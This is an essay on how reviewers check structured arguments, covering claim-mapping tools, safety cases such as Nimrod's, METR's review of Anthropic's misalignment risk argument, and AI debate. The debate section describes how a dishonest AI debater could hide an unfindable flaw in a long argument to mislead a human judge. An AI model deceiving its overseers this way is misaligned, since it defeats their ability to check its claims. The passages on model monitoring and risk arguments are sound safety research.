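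A failed leaf also shows which conclusions to revisit. Suppose the council also relied on the same police practice in reports on a speed camera and a school crossing. If S2 fails, all three conclusions need another look, but someone reading the reports separately may never notice that they share a premise. Even when every sub-claim meets the four conditions, the map may still lack one it needs, such as a sub-claim about the lower speed limit.

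### Recording science claim by claim

Scientists have the council's problem on a larger scale. A citation usually points to a whole paper, so the reader has to find the sentence or figure that supports the claim. Several groups have tried to record individual claims and the connections between them.

Uren, Buckingham Shum and colleagues built ClaiMaker at the Open University in Britain and describe it in *Sensemaking Tools for Understanding Research Literatures* (2005). A researcher summarises an idea in a short phrase and links it to another, choosing the link from a fixed list that includes "proves", "is evidence against" and "is capable of causing". Each link has a positive or negative polarity and a high or low weight, so a search can gather everything that challenges an idea, whichever wording the contributors chose. For each link, the system also stores the contributor's name and a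 pointer to the paper behind it.

Uren mapped the literature on link analysis, which covers citations, co-authorship and web links, as a claim network. The work took several weeks and produced more than 290 nodes, more than 340 links and 64 document nodes. Six research students then answered eleven questions about the literature. Three used the network, and three used a 2,300-word review that Uren had written from it. The network group averaged 12.8 marks out of 22 and took 105 minutes, while the review group averaged 14.2 and took 43 minutes. Uren and colleagues conclude that people can understand a claim network they didn't make. Six students are too few to support a much stronger conclusion, and the network group already knew the ideas behind the system.

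The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One student searched the network for problems to work on, found the node "clustering coefficient decays with time", and proposed a project to reduce these "decays". The phrase only describes a number that gets smaller as a social network grows. The node had no context, and a sentence or two would have prevented the error. The fixed list of links also made it hard to record claims accurately. A paper had called some examples "indicative of the topic drift potential" of an algorithm, but the nearest available link was "is capable of causing", which Uren and colleagues admit is rather stronger.

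Nanopublications, which Paul Groth, Andrew Gibson and Jan Velterop described in 2010, each contain one assertion in a form that computers can read, for example that a certain gene is associated with a certain disease. Each also records where the assertion came from, and who published it and when. By 2018, Tobias Kuhn and colleagues had counted more than ten million nanopublications, mostly converted from existing biomedical databases. A reviewer can trace such an assertion to its origin, but the format does not require anyone to explain the reasoning behind it.

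Micropublications, which Tim Clark, Paolo Ciccarese and Carole Goble proposed in 2014, can include the reasoning behind a claim. The simplest is a sentence with its author's name. The fullest links a claim to the data, methods and earlier papers that support it, and to anything that challenges it, in a structure partly based on Toulmin's model of argument. A reader can then trace a much-cited claim back through earlier papers and check whether the chain ends in data. Jodi Schneider and colleagues tried micropublications on evidence about drug interactions, but they have not spread far beyond similar projects.

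Joel Chan of the University of Maryland and colleagues have developed discourse graphs, which fit into the note-taking researchers already do. Using a plug-in for an ordinary notes program, a researcher labels notes as questions, claims or evidence and links them. Evidence is a specific result from one study, while a claim generalises beyond it. Matthew Akamatsu's cell biology laboratory at the University of Washington has used the graphs for its own experiments as well as for published work.

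*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. It starts with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, and that they could not be compared because their methods differed.

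In "claim dependency graphs", users link a claim to the statements it depends on, which can be as specific as one plot in one paper. Anyone can ask what those statements depend on, and the chain stops at statements that the people in that debate accept. Users can mark a connection as weak or strong, and they can keep rival versions of a graph because researchers may disagree about what a claim depends on. If an assumption turns out to be false, the system marks the claims above it as dubious and alerts anyone who follows them.

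Lan and colleagues don't think such graphs can replace written arguments, because the reasons for a claim are often too complex for a graph to capture fully. They call the graph a scratchpad for discussion and don't expect any graph to be exhaustive. That seems right, and it limits how much the first condition can help. A reviewer may still have to read several pages of prose to judge one node, though the graph shows which pages. The proposal has no users yet.

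*Symposium* (Pratt, 2026) has the format that comes closest to meeting the four conditions. It is a specification for small research communities whose AI agents publish their work to a permanent shared record. Authors must state the scope of each claim and give a reason for any claim that the argument merely assumes. They must also explain how each piece of evidence bears on the claim, and may add a "criterion", the result that would have been inconsistent with the claim. Arguments may cite only the conclusions of earlier arguments and material that its publisher has declared to be potential evidence, so an agent can't treat a remark in somebody's introduction as a finding.

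Pratt illustrates this with an invented study of lung cancer. Suppressing a gene called MYC stopped growth in four cell lines, and the fictional authors conclude that lung adenocarcinoma cells in general depend on MYC. The record cites the four results and the general conclusion separately, with a warning that both come from one study and do not corroborate each other. By the record's criterion, the claim about the four lines would have been weaker if one of them had kept growing. A reviewer can accept that claim and reject the generalisation.

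Symposium's software can check that an author has filled in the required fields, but only a reader can tell whether the contents are good. Pratt accepts this limit and hopes that having to write something will make an agent think about it. Symposium has working software, but the only published record is synthetic, and trials with a range of researchers are still to come.

Nanopublications became numerous because a program can convert a database into them. Nobody has found a way to record reasons with as little effort. Doing so for one literature takes several weeks, which is more time than most researchers would spend. Pratt expects AI agents to make detailed records practical to produce. If they do, there will be too few people to read them.

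### When a reviewer agrees for a different reason

A review of an AI company's safety argument shows why verdicts on the sub-claims matter even when everyone accepts the top claim. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight numbered claims to argue that the company's Claude models posed little risk of catastrophe from pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claims 2 to 4 concern how likely and harmful various kinds of misalignment are, and Claims 5 and 6 concern whether safeguards would prevent the harm. Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, is in effect a side claim, since the other claims cover the risk only if Anthropic has thought of the important threats. Claim 8 deals with misalignment that someone engineers deliberately.

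Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

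METR accepted the conclusion largely on a branch already in the argument, one close to Claim 1, and found the other branches weaker than Anthropic did. Someone who heard only that METR agreed would miss this distinction, which matters for the next model. Confidence in the training might carry over to a more capable system, but confidence based on limited capabilities has to be re-established whenever capabilities grow.

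The public could not fully repeat the check because Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally careful reader of the public version might therefore have judged the monitoring more favourably.

The problem was larger in November, when METR published two further assessments after getting much wider access to Anthropic's data. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the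 other assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

METR's independence in the other sense is also a matter of degree. Anthropic could veto the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR responded to comments by changing some wording and improving its methodology, but did not change its conclusions. For a September evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) reported that it worked under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Such disclosures help a reader decide how far to trust a reviewer. But a reviewer with no stake may still do the job badly, like the independent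 adviser who approved the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft without reading the reports behind it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wants to reduce the need for that trust. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the company. Accessible evidence can partly make up for a reviewer's stake in the outcome, because someone else can repeat the work.

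Cotra also doubts that checking claims one by one is the right task at present, because AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Cotra adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions, and would have investigators form their own hypotheses and look for new evidence. Most of the companies' claims fail the first and third of the four conditions, so it makes sense to improve them before dividing them among reviewers.

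### A flaw that nobody can find

Checking sub-claims separately assumes that a bad argument has a bad part, and that a careful reviewer who reaches that part will recognise it. Beth Barnes, later one of the three METR reviewers, and Paul Christiano gave a reason to doubt this in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). They were studying debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge who knows less than they do. One debater breaks its answer into sub-claims, and the other picks one to dispute. The first then breaks down the disputed claim, and the process repeats until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to settle. A dishonest debater should lose, because the honest one can trace the error to a claim the judge can settle.

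This works only if the honest debater knows which sub-claim to dispute. Barnes and Christiano realised that a dishonest debater could offer a very long argument that contains a flaw somewhere, without either side knowing where. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false and still be unable to identify the flaw. Cross-examining the dishonest debater doesn't help, since that debater doesn't know where it is either. The judge can't distinguish the argument from a long one that is sound.

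Suppose, for example, that someone argues a certain 600-digit number is prime by listing an enormous number of ranges and claiming that each contains no factor. A quick test can show that the number is not prime without revealing any factor. At least one of the claims is then false, but finding it means factoring the number, which no published method can do in a reasonable time for a typical number of that size. Reviewers who searched a few thousand of the ranges would almost certainly find nothing wrong.

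The same thing can happen with far fewer claims. Suppose exactly one of a hundred leaf claims is false and nobody has any idea which. Each reviewer should then be 99% confident of the leaf they review. All hundred reports would be favourable and perfectly calibrated, but the chance that all the leaves are true would be zero. This is the lower Fréchet bound, 100 × 0.99 − 99 = 0, while the product rule would give 0.37.

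In Pollock's terms, the objector has a rebutting defeater for the top claim but no undercutting defeater for any step. A map for reviewers should therefore accept an objection to the top claim even when every leaf has passed. Requiring objectors to name the faulty step would favour whoever writes the longest argument. Never requiring this would be no better, because anyone who dislikes the conclusion of a long, sound argument could insist that it contains a mistake somewhere.

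Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras address this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, still breaks the claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each sub-claim and no longer has to find the false one. The prover then chooses a sub-claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether that probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim until the judge can settle what is left.

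The estimator can answer 99% for each of the hundred leaves. A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is cannot show that any of these figures is wrong, so the estimator can doubt the whole argument without locating the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses. In earlier versions of debate, the honest debater might have had to solve a problem as hard as factoring the number.

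The main assumption, stability, is that a true claim has an argument in which small changes to the probabilities of the sub-claims make little difference to the probability of the top claim. A long chain of sub-claims that must all be true does not meet this condition. With 50 independent sub-claims, an estimator could lower every probability from 0.99 to 0.98, an error too small for the prover to expose. The probability of the top claim, which is their product, would drop from 0.61 to 0.36, and a true conclusion would be rated probably false. The proof also assumes that the judge answers the small questions at the bottom correctly.

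Nobody knows how many important claims have stable arguments. Convergent support, such as the council's measurements of drivers' speeds, makes stability more likely because no single branch has to support the conclusion alone.

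## Assurance cases: claim hierarchies written for a reviewer

In some industries, a company must convince a reviewer before it may run its plant or sell its product. It does this with an assurance case, a claim hierarchy whose top claim is that a system has a required property. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. The top claim covers only a stated use. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) quotes a common definition, under which the system must be safe "for a given application in a given environment".

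Safety cases developed in response to disasters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Early safety cases had no fixed structure. According to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), the requirement for an explicit argument dates from the 1970s, and engineers began to organise the argument around claims and evidence in the 1990s.

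*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* explains that anyone who wants to operate an offshore oil or gas facility in Britain or Australia must produce a safety case. Standards also require one for railway systems and cars, according to *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015). The developer writes and checks the case, then a regulator or certification authority decides whether to accept it. This outside reviewer usually knows less about the system than the developer and may have a lot to read. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that a case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

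### Goal Structuring Notation and Claims-Arguments-Evidence

Most authors who draw their cases as diagrams use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which gives each kind of statement its own shape. The definitions below follow Holloway's *Safety Case Notations*, and the last column gives the nearest part of Toulmin's model.

| Element | What it contains | Nearest part in Toulmin |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim that the argument should establish | Claim |
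| Strategy | The method for splitting a goal into further goals | Part of the warrant |
| Solution | The evidence that the system meets a goal | Data |
| Context | Information that a reader needs, such as a definition | None |
| Assumption | A statement that the author takes as true without argument | Data that nobody has supported |
| Justification | The reason why a solution is sufficient evidence | Warrant or backing |

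Holloway's example is a control system with three known hazards. Part of the argument, slightly reworded, looks like this as an outline:

- Goal: The control system is acceptably safe.
  - Context: the definition of "acceptably safe"
  - Goal: The design eliminates or sufficiently reduces every identified hazard.
    - Context: the list of hazards and the limit for each
    - Strategy: argue over each of the three hazards
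      - Goal: Hazard H1 cannot occur.
        - Solution: formal verification
      - Goal: Hazard H2 has a probability below one in a million per year.
        - Justification: one in a million is the limit for catastrophic hazards
        - Solution: fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to the failures that could cause it

The outline omits the third hazard and a second branch about how the developers wrote the software. It also includes no assumptions; one might be that the operator services the system every year.

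Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has the three elements in its name. A claim corresponds to a goal in GSN, and evidence corresponds to a solution. The argument is a box between a claim and its support, where the author explains why the support is enough. In CAE, the author would write an argument between the fault tree analysis and the claim about H2, whereas in GSN this justification is optional.

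Hawkins writes that all such notations build on Toulmin, but they follow him only in part. A strategy such as "Argue over each of the three hazards" shows how the author split the goal, but it gives no reason to think that there are only three hazards, which a warrant for this step would need. Yu and colleagues describe the strategy as embodying the rules of inference, but many strategies contain less than that.

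Neither notation has a separate element for Toulmin's qualifier. Hawkins uses the example of an insulin pump with the top claim "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use", and treats "adequately" as the qualification. But that word changes the claim itself, while Toulmin's "presumably" indicates how well the data support the claim. GSN's basic elements also don't include rebuttals. An extension to the standard lets an author add rebutting and undercutting defeaters and mark an element as defeated, but a diagram without the extension contains only reasons in favour.

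### Holloway's case for text

Holloway doubted in 2008 that safety arguments needed diagrams. Some people take in words more easily than pictures, and he counts himself among them. To show that text could work instead, he wrote the control system's argument in five ways: ordinary prose, prose with labels such as "claim" and "evidence", an outline, a two-column layout like a school geometry proof, and nested brackets like those in the programming language Lisp.

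Holloway argues that prose need not hide the structure of an argument, which is the usual objection to it. He says that the clearest of the safety arguments in an earlier study of fallacies was written in prose, and that lawyers and philosophers, who argue for a living, have mostly ignored diagrams. One disadvantage of the outline is that he had to enter the same list of hazards twice, because both branches of his example depend on it. A diagram could connect both branches to a single box.

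Holloway had not evaluated any of the five forms, and people who prefer text do not necessarily find more errors in it. He predicted that engineers would eventually work mainly in text and use diagrams only as a supplement. GSN remains popular, but Yu and colleagues converted their diagrams to labelled prose so that language models could review them. Holloway's prediction may still come true, though for a reason he did not give.

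### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known safety case, for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, is a bad one. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of finishing, the crew had warnings of fire and smoke. They turned towards Kandahar, but about six minutes after the first warning the aircraft exploded at around 3,000 feet, killing all 14 people on board.

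The Defence Secretary appointed the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), covers thirty years of the aircraft's history. According to the executive summary, which Parallel Project Training reproduces in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the most likely cause was that fuel overflowed during refuelling and a hot duct ignited it. The design flaws behind the fire dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The fire started in a bay that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

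The Nimrod's safety case should have revealed the danger. It took from April 2001 to March 2005 to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from Haddon-Cave's review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems, whose predecessor companies had designed the aircraft, carried out the first two phases. A project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. They concluded that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave found that most of those involved had assumed this from the start, because Nimrods had flown for 30 years.

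BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry's team had delegated the project to a relatively junior person and did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully before signing them off. The ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports.

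Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the air and ground crews who worked with Nimrods had no part in writing the case, and that very few knew it existed. Final approval came during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon. The speech describes the case as entirely outsourced to the manufacturer, which is a simplification, since the ministry's own team rated H73.

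### Whether the form was to blame

In the review's summary, Haddon-Cave blames the way this safety case was prepared. He concluded that a competent case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, and he recommended that the ministry keep safety cases in a slimmer form. However, MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* says the review cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident.

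Most of what went wrong would have ruined any kind of document. No notation helps a reviewer who doesn't read the report, and a plain list of hazards would have shown that H73 was still open. A claim hierarchy would, if anything, have made this easier to see. A goal for H73 with no solution beneath it looks incomplete, and the claim that "every hazard is acceptable" cannot support the top claim while 40% of the hazards are open.

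Some of the faults Haddon-Cave found in military safety cases in general do concern their form. Authors began with the claim that the aircraft was safe and looked for support. They gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, which is easy to do in a diagram that gives every goal a box. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN charts that were yards long, and he warned of a "false comfort in complexity". He also cited Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, on how elaborate coloured diagrams can make both authors and readers overconfident.

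Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", and he endorsed advice from Kelly and John McDermid that the top claim should be that the risks are controlled. The new wording might remind authors to look for risks, but they would still have to argue for the conclusion they know their employer wants.

### The objection from confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks this pressure is a reason not to regulate with safety cases at all. She set out the argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised it in *NYTimes* (2014), a mailing-list post. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to read other evidence in the same light, so an engineer asked to show that a system is safe will tend to collect signs of safety. Leveson says that reviewers have the same bias and that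 most of the published safety cases she has seen were incorrect.

Even researchers who work on safety cases accept much of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some other criticisms, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only after the design is finished, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs goes further and reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce an unbiased case.

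Wilkinson, who helped develop the British and Australian rules for offshore safety cases, replies that a good regulator corrects the author's bias by challenging the case rigorously. Leveson doubts that governments will pay for this. No regulator can be an expert in every type of argument a company might make, and there may be too few regulators. According to her 2014 figures, Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. They agree that a safety case needs a capable and sceptical reader but disagree about whether it will get one.

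Hawkins tries to make the author more sceptical instead. In his method, the author writes one level of the hierarchy, then looks for counter-arguments and counter-evidence before writing the next. At this stage, the top claim about the infusion pump is a proposal that the author tests and may have to give up. He also separates the argument about hazards from arguments for trusting the evidence, such as those about the competence of the staff. When authors mix the two, readers lose track of how the design deals with each hazard.

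### Assurance 2.0

Hawkins thinks the existing notations are good enough. Bloomfield and Rushby also keep the tree of claims, but they want stricter rules for the steps and the evidence, and a record of every serious objection.

Bloomfield and Rushby first ask that the steps be deductive, so that the parent claim must be true if its sub-claims are. Safety arguments rarely meet this standard. The argument over three hazards, for example, meets it only with a side claim that there are no others, and that claim needs its own evidence. If the author can't yet make a step deductive, they suggest adding a side claim that amounts to "something missing here", which stays on the diagram without support until somebody deals with it.

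The steps are still in ordinary language, and philosophers call this approach natural-language deductivism. It treats an informal argument as an approximation to a valid proof, but with premises that are only plausible, so the conclusion is only plausible too. The uncertainty moves from the line between two boxes into a box of its own. A reader who accepted S1 to S4 but doubted the council's conclusion had no such box. As with Toulmin's warrants, an author can always word a side claim to fit, so the rule helps only if the side claim has content of its own.

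Bloomfield and Rushby next ask whether the evidence distinguishes the claim from its negation. One measure they recommend, from the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, compares how likely the evidence e would be if the claim c were true and if it were false:

weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] ÷ [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

The weight is near 1 for strong evidence, 0 for evidence that is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability that recorded crashes would halve is 0.5 if the roundabout reduced crashes and 0.1 if it did not. The weight is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67. If the reviewer then learns that the speed limit also fell, the probabilities of a halving might rise to 0.6 and 0.4, and the weight of the same crash records would drop to 0.2. The calculation counters confirmation bias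 because it forces the author to imagine that the claim is false.

In practice, Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these probabilities and prefer "low", "medium" and "high". They do not express confidence in the case as a single number, though their later method calculates one.

The third requirement is to search for defeaters and record each one with its answer. An author may even build a countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby count belief in the top claim as justified only when the author has dealt with all identified doubts and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. The author must know about any remaining doubts and have decided to accept them. Nobody can be certain of having thought of every doubt, so a reviewer can only judge how thorough the search was.

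The Nimrod case suggests that these rules would help but would not be enough on their own. Deductive steps would have required an answer to every open hazard before anyone could conclude that the aircraft was safe. But H73 was already recorded as open, and the people who should have acted on that record did not read it, or gave the hazard a rating that let the project finish. A team that believes its aircraft is "safe anyway" could dismiss a list of defeaters just as quickly.

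### Whether safety cases make systems safer

Leveson and Wilkinson agree that few rigorous studies have tested whether safety cases reduce accidents. The effect is hard to measure because major accidents are rare and a country that adopts safety cases usually changes other things as well. Habli and colleagues point out that the same question applies to every safety activity.

The statistics people cite do little to settle whether safety cases work. Leveson wrote in 2011 that offshore oil production and some other industries with safety cases have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that the paper gives no source for this and that North Sea data do not support it. Leveson also observes that civil aviation has one of the best safety records and relies on detailed rules instead. This overstates the contrast, at least for Britain, where the CAA's aviation guidance, *CAP 760* (2010),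 includes a step for documenting claims, arguments and evidence in a safety case. Leveson also reports that some of the American companies promoting safety cases hoped to escape strict procedures. Wilkinson denies that this was the motive for the British offshore rules.

The best evidence on what practitioners think comes from a 2003 literature review, quoted by Wilkinson, that the consultants Vectra wrote for the British safety regulator. It found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never before thought about their operations in such a structured way. Opinions were mixed on whether the rules had improved safety culture, and some companies doubted that the benefits were worth the cost. These findings are mostly perceptions, and people who have spent months on a safety case have a reason to think it worthwhile.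 Still, the findings suggest that writing a safety case can be useful even if nobody reads it.

### Language models as reviewers

If skilled readers are scarce, software might take over some of the reading. Yu and colleagues tested four language models on four published assurance cases, among them the cases for a painkiller pump and for a component of Baidu's self-driving software. They took four criteria from the GSN standard, in increasing order of difficulty:

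- Argument comprehension: can the reviewer identify each claim and trace it to its evidence?
- Well-formedness: does the structure contain errors, such as circular arguments or claims without support?
- Expressive sufficiency: is the wording complete and unambiguous?
- Argument criticism and defeat: do the premises together support the conclusion, and what would defeat it?

Each model reviewed every case on each criterion five times with each of three types of prompt, for a total of 960 reviews. The models rated the cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed), and their average ratings all fell between 2.5 and 3.75. But they hardly agreed on which cases were better. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Kappa is only a rough guide here because there were four cases and the ratings were close together.

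One of the researchers then graded the reviews, again from 1 (best) to 5. Average informativeness scores were between 2.65 and 3.65 when the prompt only named and described the criterion. They improved to between 1.1 and 2.05 when the prompt also included instructions to list each issue, describe it and suggest a remedy. For example, DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the goal "'Overinfusion' is mitigated" had nothing beneath it, the sort of gap that mattered in the Nimrod case, and proposed adding test results.

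All four models also fabricated content, such as elements that were not in the case. They sometimes missed duplicated labels even when prompted to list them, which a simple program could do reliably. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to check and refine the reviews.

The study can't show what share of the real flaws the models found, because no public set of cases comes with an agreed list of flaws. An informative review may still miss the most important problem. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are much more capable, so the scores are weak evidence of what models can do now. Without an agreed list of flaws, current models would be just as hard to measure.

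### Safety cases for advanced AI

Interest in safety cases for AI systems grew in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reports that academics, governments and developers were considering them for the most advanced general-purpose systems. The top claim would be that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given way, but the rest of the argument was largely unclear.

An assurance case for an infusion pump can divide its top claim by hazard, because engineers know roughly how pumps harm patients. The misalignment section of Anthropic's 2026 *Risk Report* instead divides its top claim mainly by the reasons why a catastrophe is unlikely. Its side claim, that the list of threats is sufficient, is harder to support for a new technology. The section is close to what Haddon-Cave called a risk case, since it concludes that a risk is low.

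METR, the report's outside reviewer, could publish its disagreements, but unlike an authority that certifies aircraft, it had no power to withhold approval.

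## Ordinary language: ambiguity, unstated premises and rival readings

The boxes in an argument map nearly always contain sentences in ordinary language, whatever the notation. Two careful people can read the same sentence differently and so review different arguments. The author may also have left out part of the argument, which each reader then has to guess.

### How a sentence can mislead a reviewer

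An ambiguous sentence has two or more distinct meanings. Suppose a resident writes, "All the town's roundabouts have not reduced crashes." This could mean that none of them has, or only that some have not. One roundabout that reduced crashes would refute the first claim but not the second. A reviewer who notices the ambiguity can ask the resident which one they meant, but it is easy to settle on one meaning without seeing the other.

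A vague word has one meaning but no sharp boundary. "The roundabout greatly reduced injury crashes" is true if crashes fell from 24 to 2 and false if they fell from 24 to 23, but a fall from 24 to 17 is a borderline case. Two reviewers might accept every figure and still disagree about the claim. The council could make the claim checkable by writing "by at least a third" instead, but that threshold is arbitrary, since a fall to 16 would meet it and a fall to 17 would not.

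Decontextualisation can put a missing name or date back into a claim, but a step from premise to conclusion may also work only in the situation where somebody took it. Hitchcock, in *The Problem of Missing Premisses*, gives an example from the philosopher Robert Ennis, who was in a car with a colleague, looking for Detroit airport. Ennis said that a sign pointed right to Chicago, so they should turn right. This was good reasoning there because the road to Chicago also led to the airport. At the airport exit, following the signs to Chicago would have taken them past the airport. Someone who saw only the premise and the conclusion on an argument map could not tell where the step stops working.

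Hedges such as "may" and "largely" make a claim safer for its author but harder to test. "The roundabout may have reduced injury crashes" is compatible with almost any crash record. "Police recording practice was largely unchanged" could mean that officers stopped recording one crash in fifty or one in five. A hedge can also disappear between boxes, as when S2 is "recording practice was largely unchanged" but the top claim is, without qualification, "the roundabout reduced crashes".

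A term that changes meaning from one box to another is harder to spot, because every sentence looks fine by itself. Suppose that for the years before the roundabout opened, the council's analyst counted every crash in which anyone reported an injury. For the later years, the analyst counted only crashes that put someone in hospital. With invented figures, the police records might contain:

| | Any reported injury | Hospital admission |
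|---|---|---|
| Three years before | 24 | 13 |
| Three years after | 23 | 12 |

The council reports a fall from 24 to 12. Each number is correct under its own definition, but applying either definition to both counts shows a fall of only one crash. S2 is still true, because the police recorded crashes the same way throughout and only the council's counting changed. The Rabbit Rule doesn't catch the error, since "injury crashes" appears in both the premise and the conclusion. A program that checks only logical form would miss it too, just as it would accept a proof that the Desert Bank is beside a river if the proof used "bank" in two senses. To find the mistake, a reviewer has to ask how the analyst arrived at each number.

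### Premises that nobody stated

Hitchcock sampled arguments from scholarly books and from calls to radio talk shows. The conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in only 6% of the scholarly arguments and 7.7% of the spoken ones. Adding a premise usually makes the conclusion follow, and logicians have long called an argument with an unstated part an enthymeme. Aristotle thought speakers leave out what the audience can supply. To show that Doreius has won a contest with a crown as its prize, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympics, because everybody knows that Olympic winners receive a crown.

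Even this argument has more than one possible missing premise. The premise might be that the Olympics award crowns, or that anyone who has won at the Olympics has won a crowned contest. Hitchcock points out that the second could be true even if the Olympics gave no crowns, provided that only people who had already won a crowned contest could enter.

The choice matters more when the argument is doubtful. The weakest premise that completes an argument is trivial, as the council's case showed. Govier's *The Problem of Missing Premises* considers it pointless to add, because it is as hard to judge as the argument itself. A more general premise gives the reviewer something to test, such as "Whenever crashes fall after a council rebuilds a junction, the rebuilding caused the fall." That premise is false, but the council never stated it and may not believe it, so a reviewer who refutes it may have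 attacked a straw man, a distorted version of the argument that is easier to defeat.

Govier illustrates this with a 1970 article by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. Hardin reasoned that since it would be acceptable to sterilise a woman after her twentieth child, it would be acceptable after whatever number of children population control required. A reader could make the argument valid by adding the principle that anything permissible in an extreme case is also permissible in a less extreme but socially important one. That principle is easy to attack, but Hardin did not state it. To Govier, the passage looks like a plain fallacy. Adding premises until the argument became valid would hide the fallacy, and treating every argument this way would turn all fallacies into valid arguments with false premises.

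Bloomfield and Rushby ask for missing premises to be added in this way in assurance cases, where it is safer because the author writes the extra premise and is accountable for it. It causes problems when a reader adds the premise on the author's behalf. It can also take a lot of writing. Govier adds five premises to a two-step argument about Voltaire's ideas of fire and still isn't sure that the first step is valid.

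Hitchcock gives another reason for denying that an unstated warrant is a missing premise. People who reason privately are not aware of leaving a premise out, and they have no audience to supply it. This relies on introspection, which is weak evidence about how people reason. Even so, a reviewer can accept that a gap on a map shows where the reader wants another reason, which the author may never have had in mind.

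Some writers benefit from leaving a premise unstated. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) describes a study of Italian campaign slogans from 2006. Voters mostly did not challenge contestable claims that a slogan only implied, but they objected at once to pilot versions that stated the same claims openly.

### Charity and its limits

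The principle of charity is to prefer, among the plausible readings of a text, one that makes the argument reasonable. This keeps reviewers from misrepresenting authors and refuting positions nobody holds. The mapper of the council's press release applied the principle by adding premise [a], that crashes fell by more than chance and regression to the mean would produce.

Govier thinks that charity can go too far. Readers who keep improving an argument end up with one of their own and have little reason to look at what the author wrote. People sometimes reason badly, and a method of reading that never allows for this will be inaccurate. Govier connects very strong charity with "steelmanning", which means answering the best version of an opposing view one can construct. Some critics object that steelmanners may distort the view, and that it is arrogant to assume they know its best defence.

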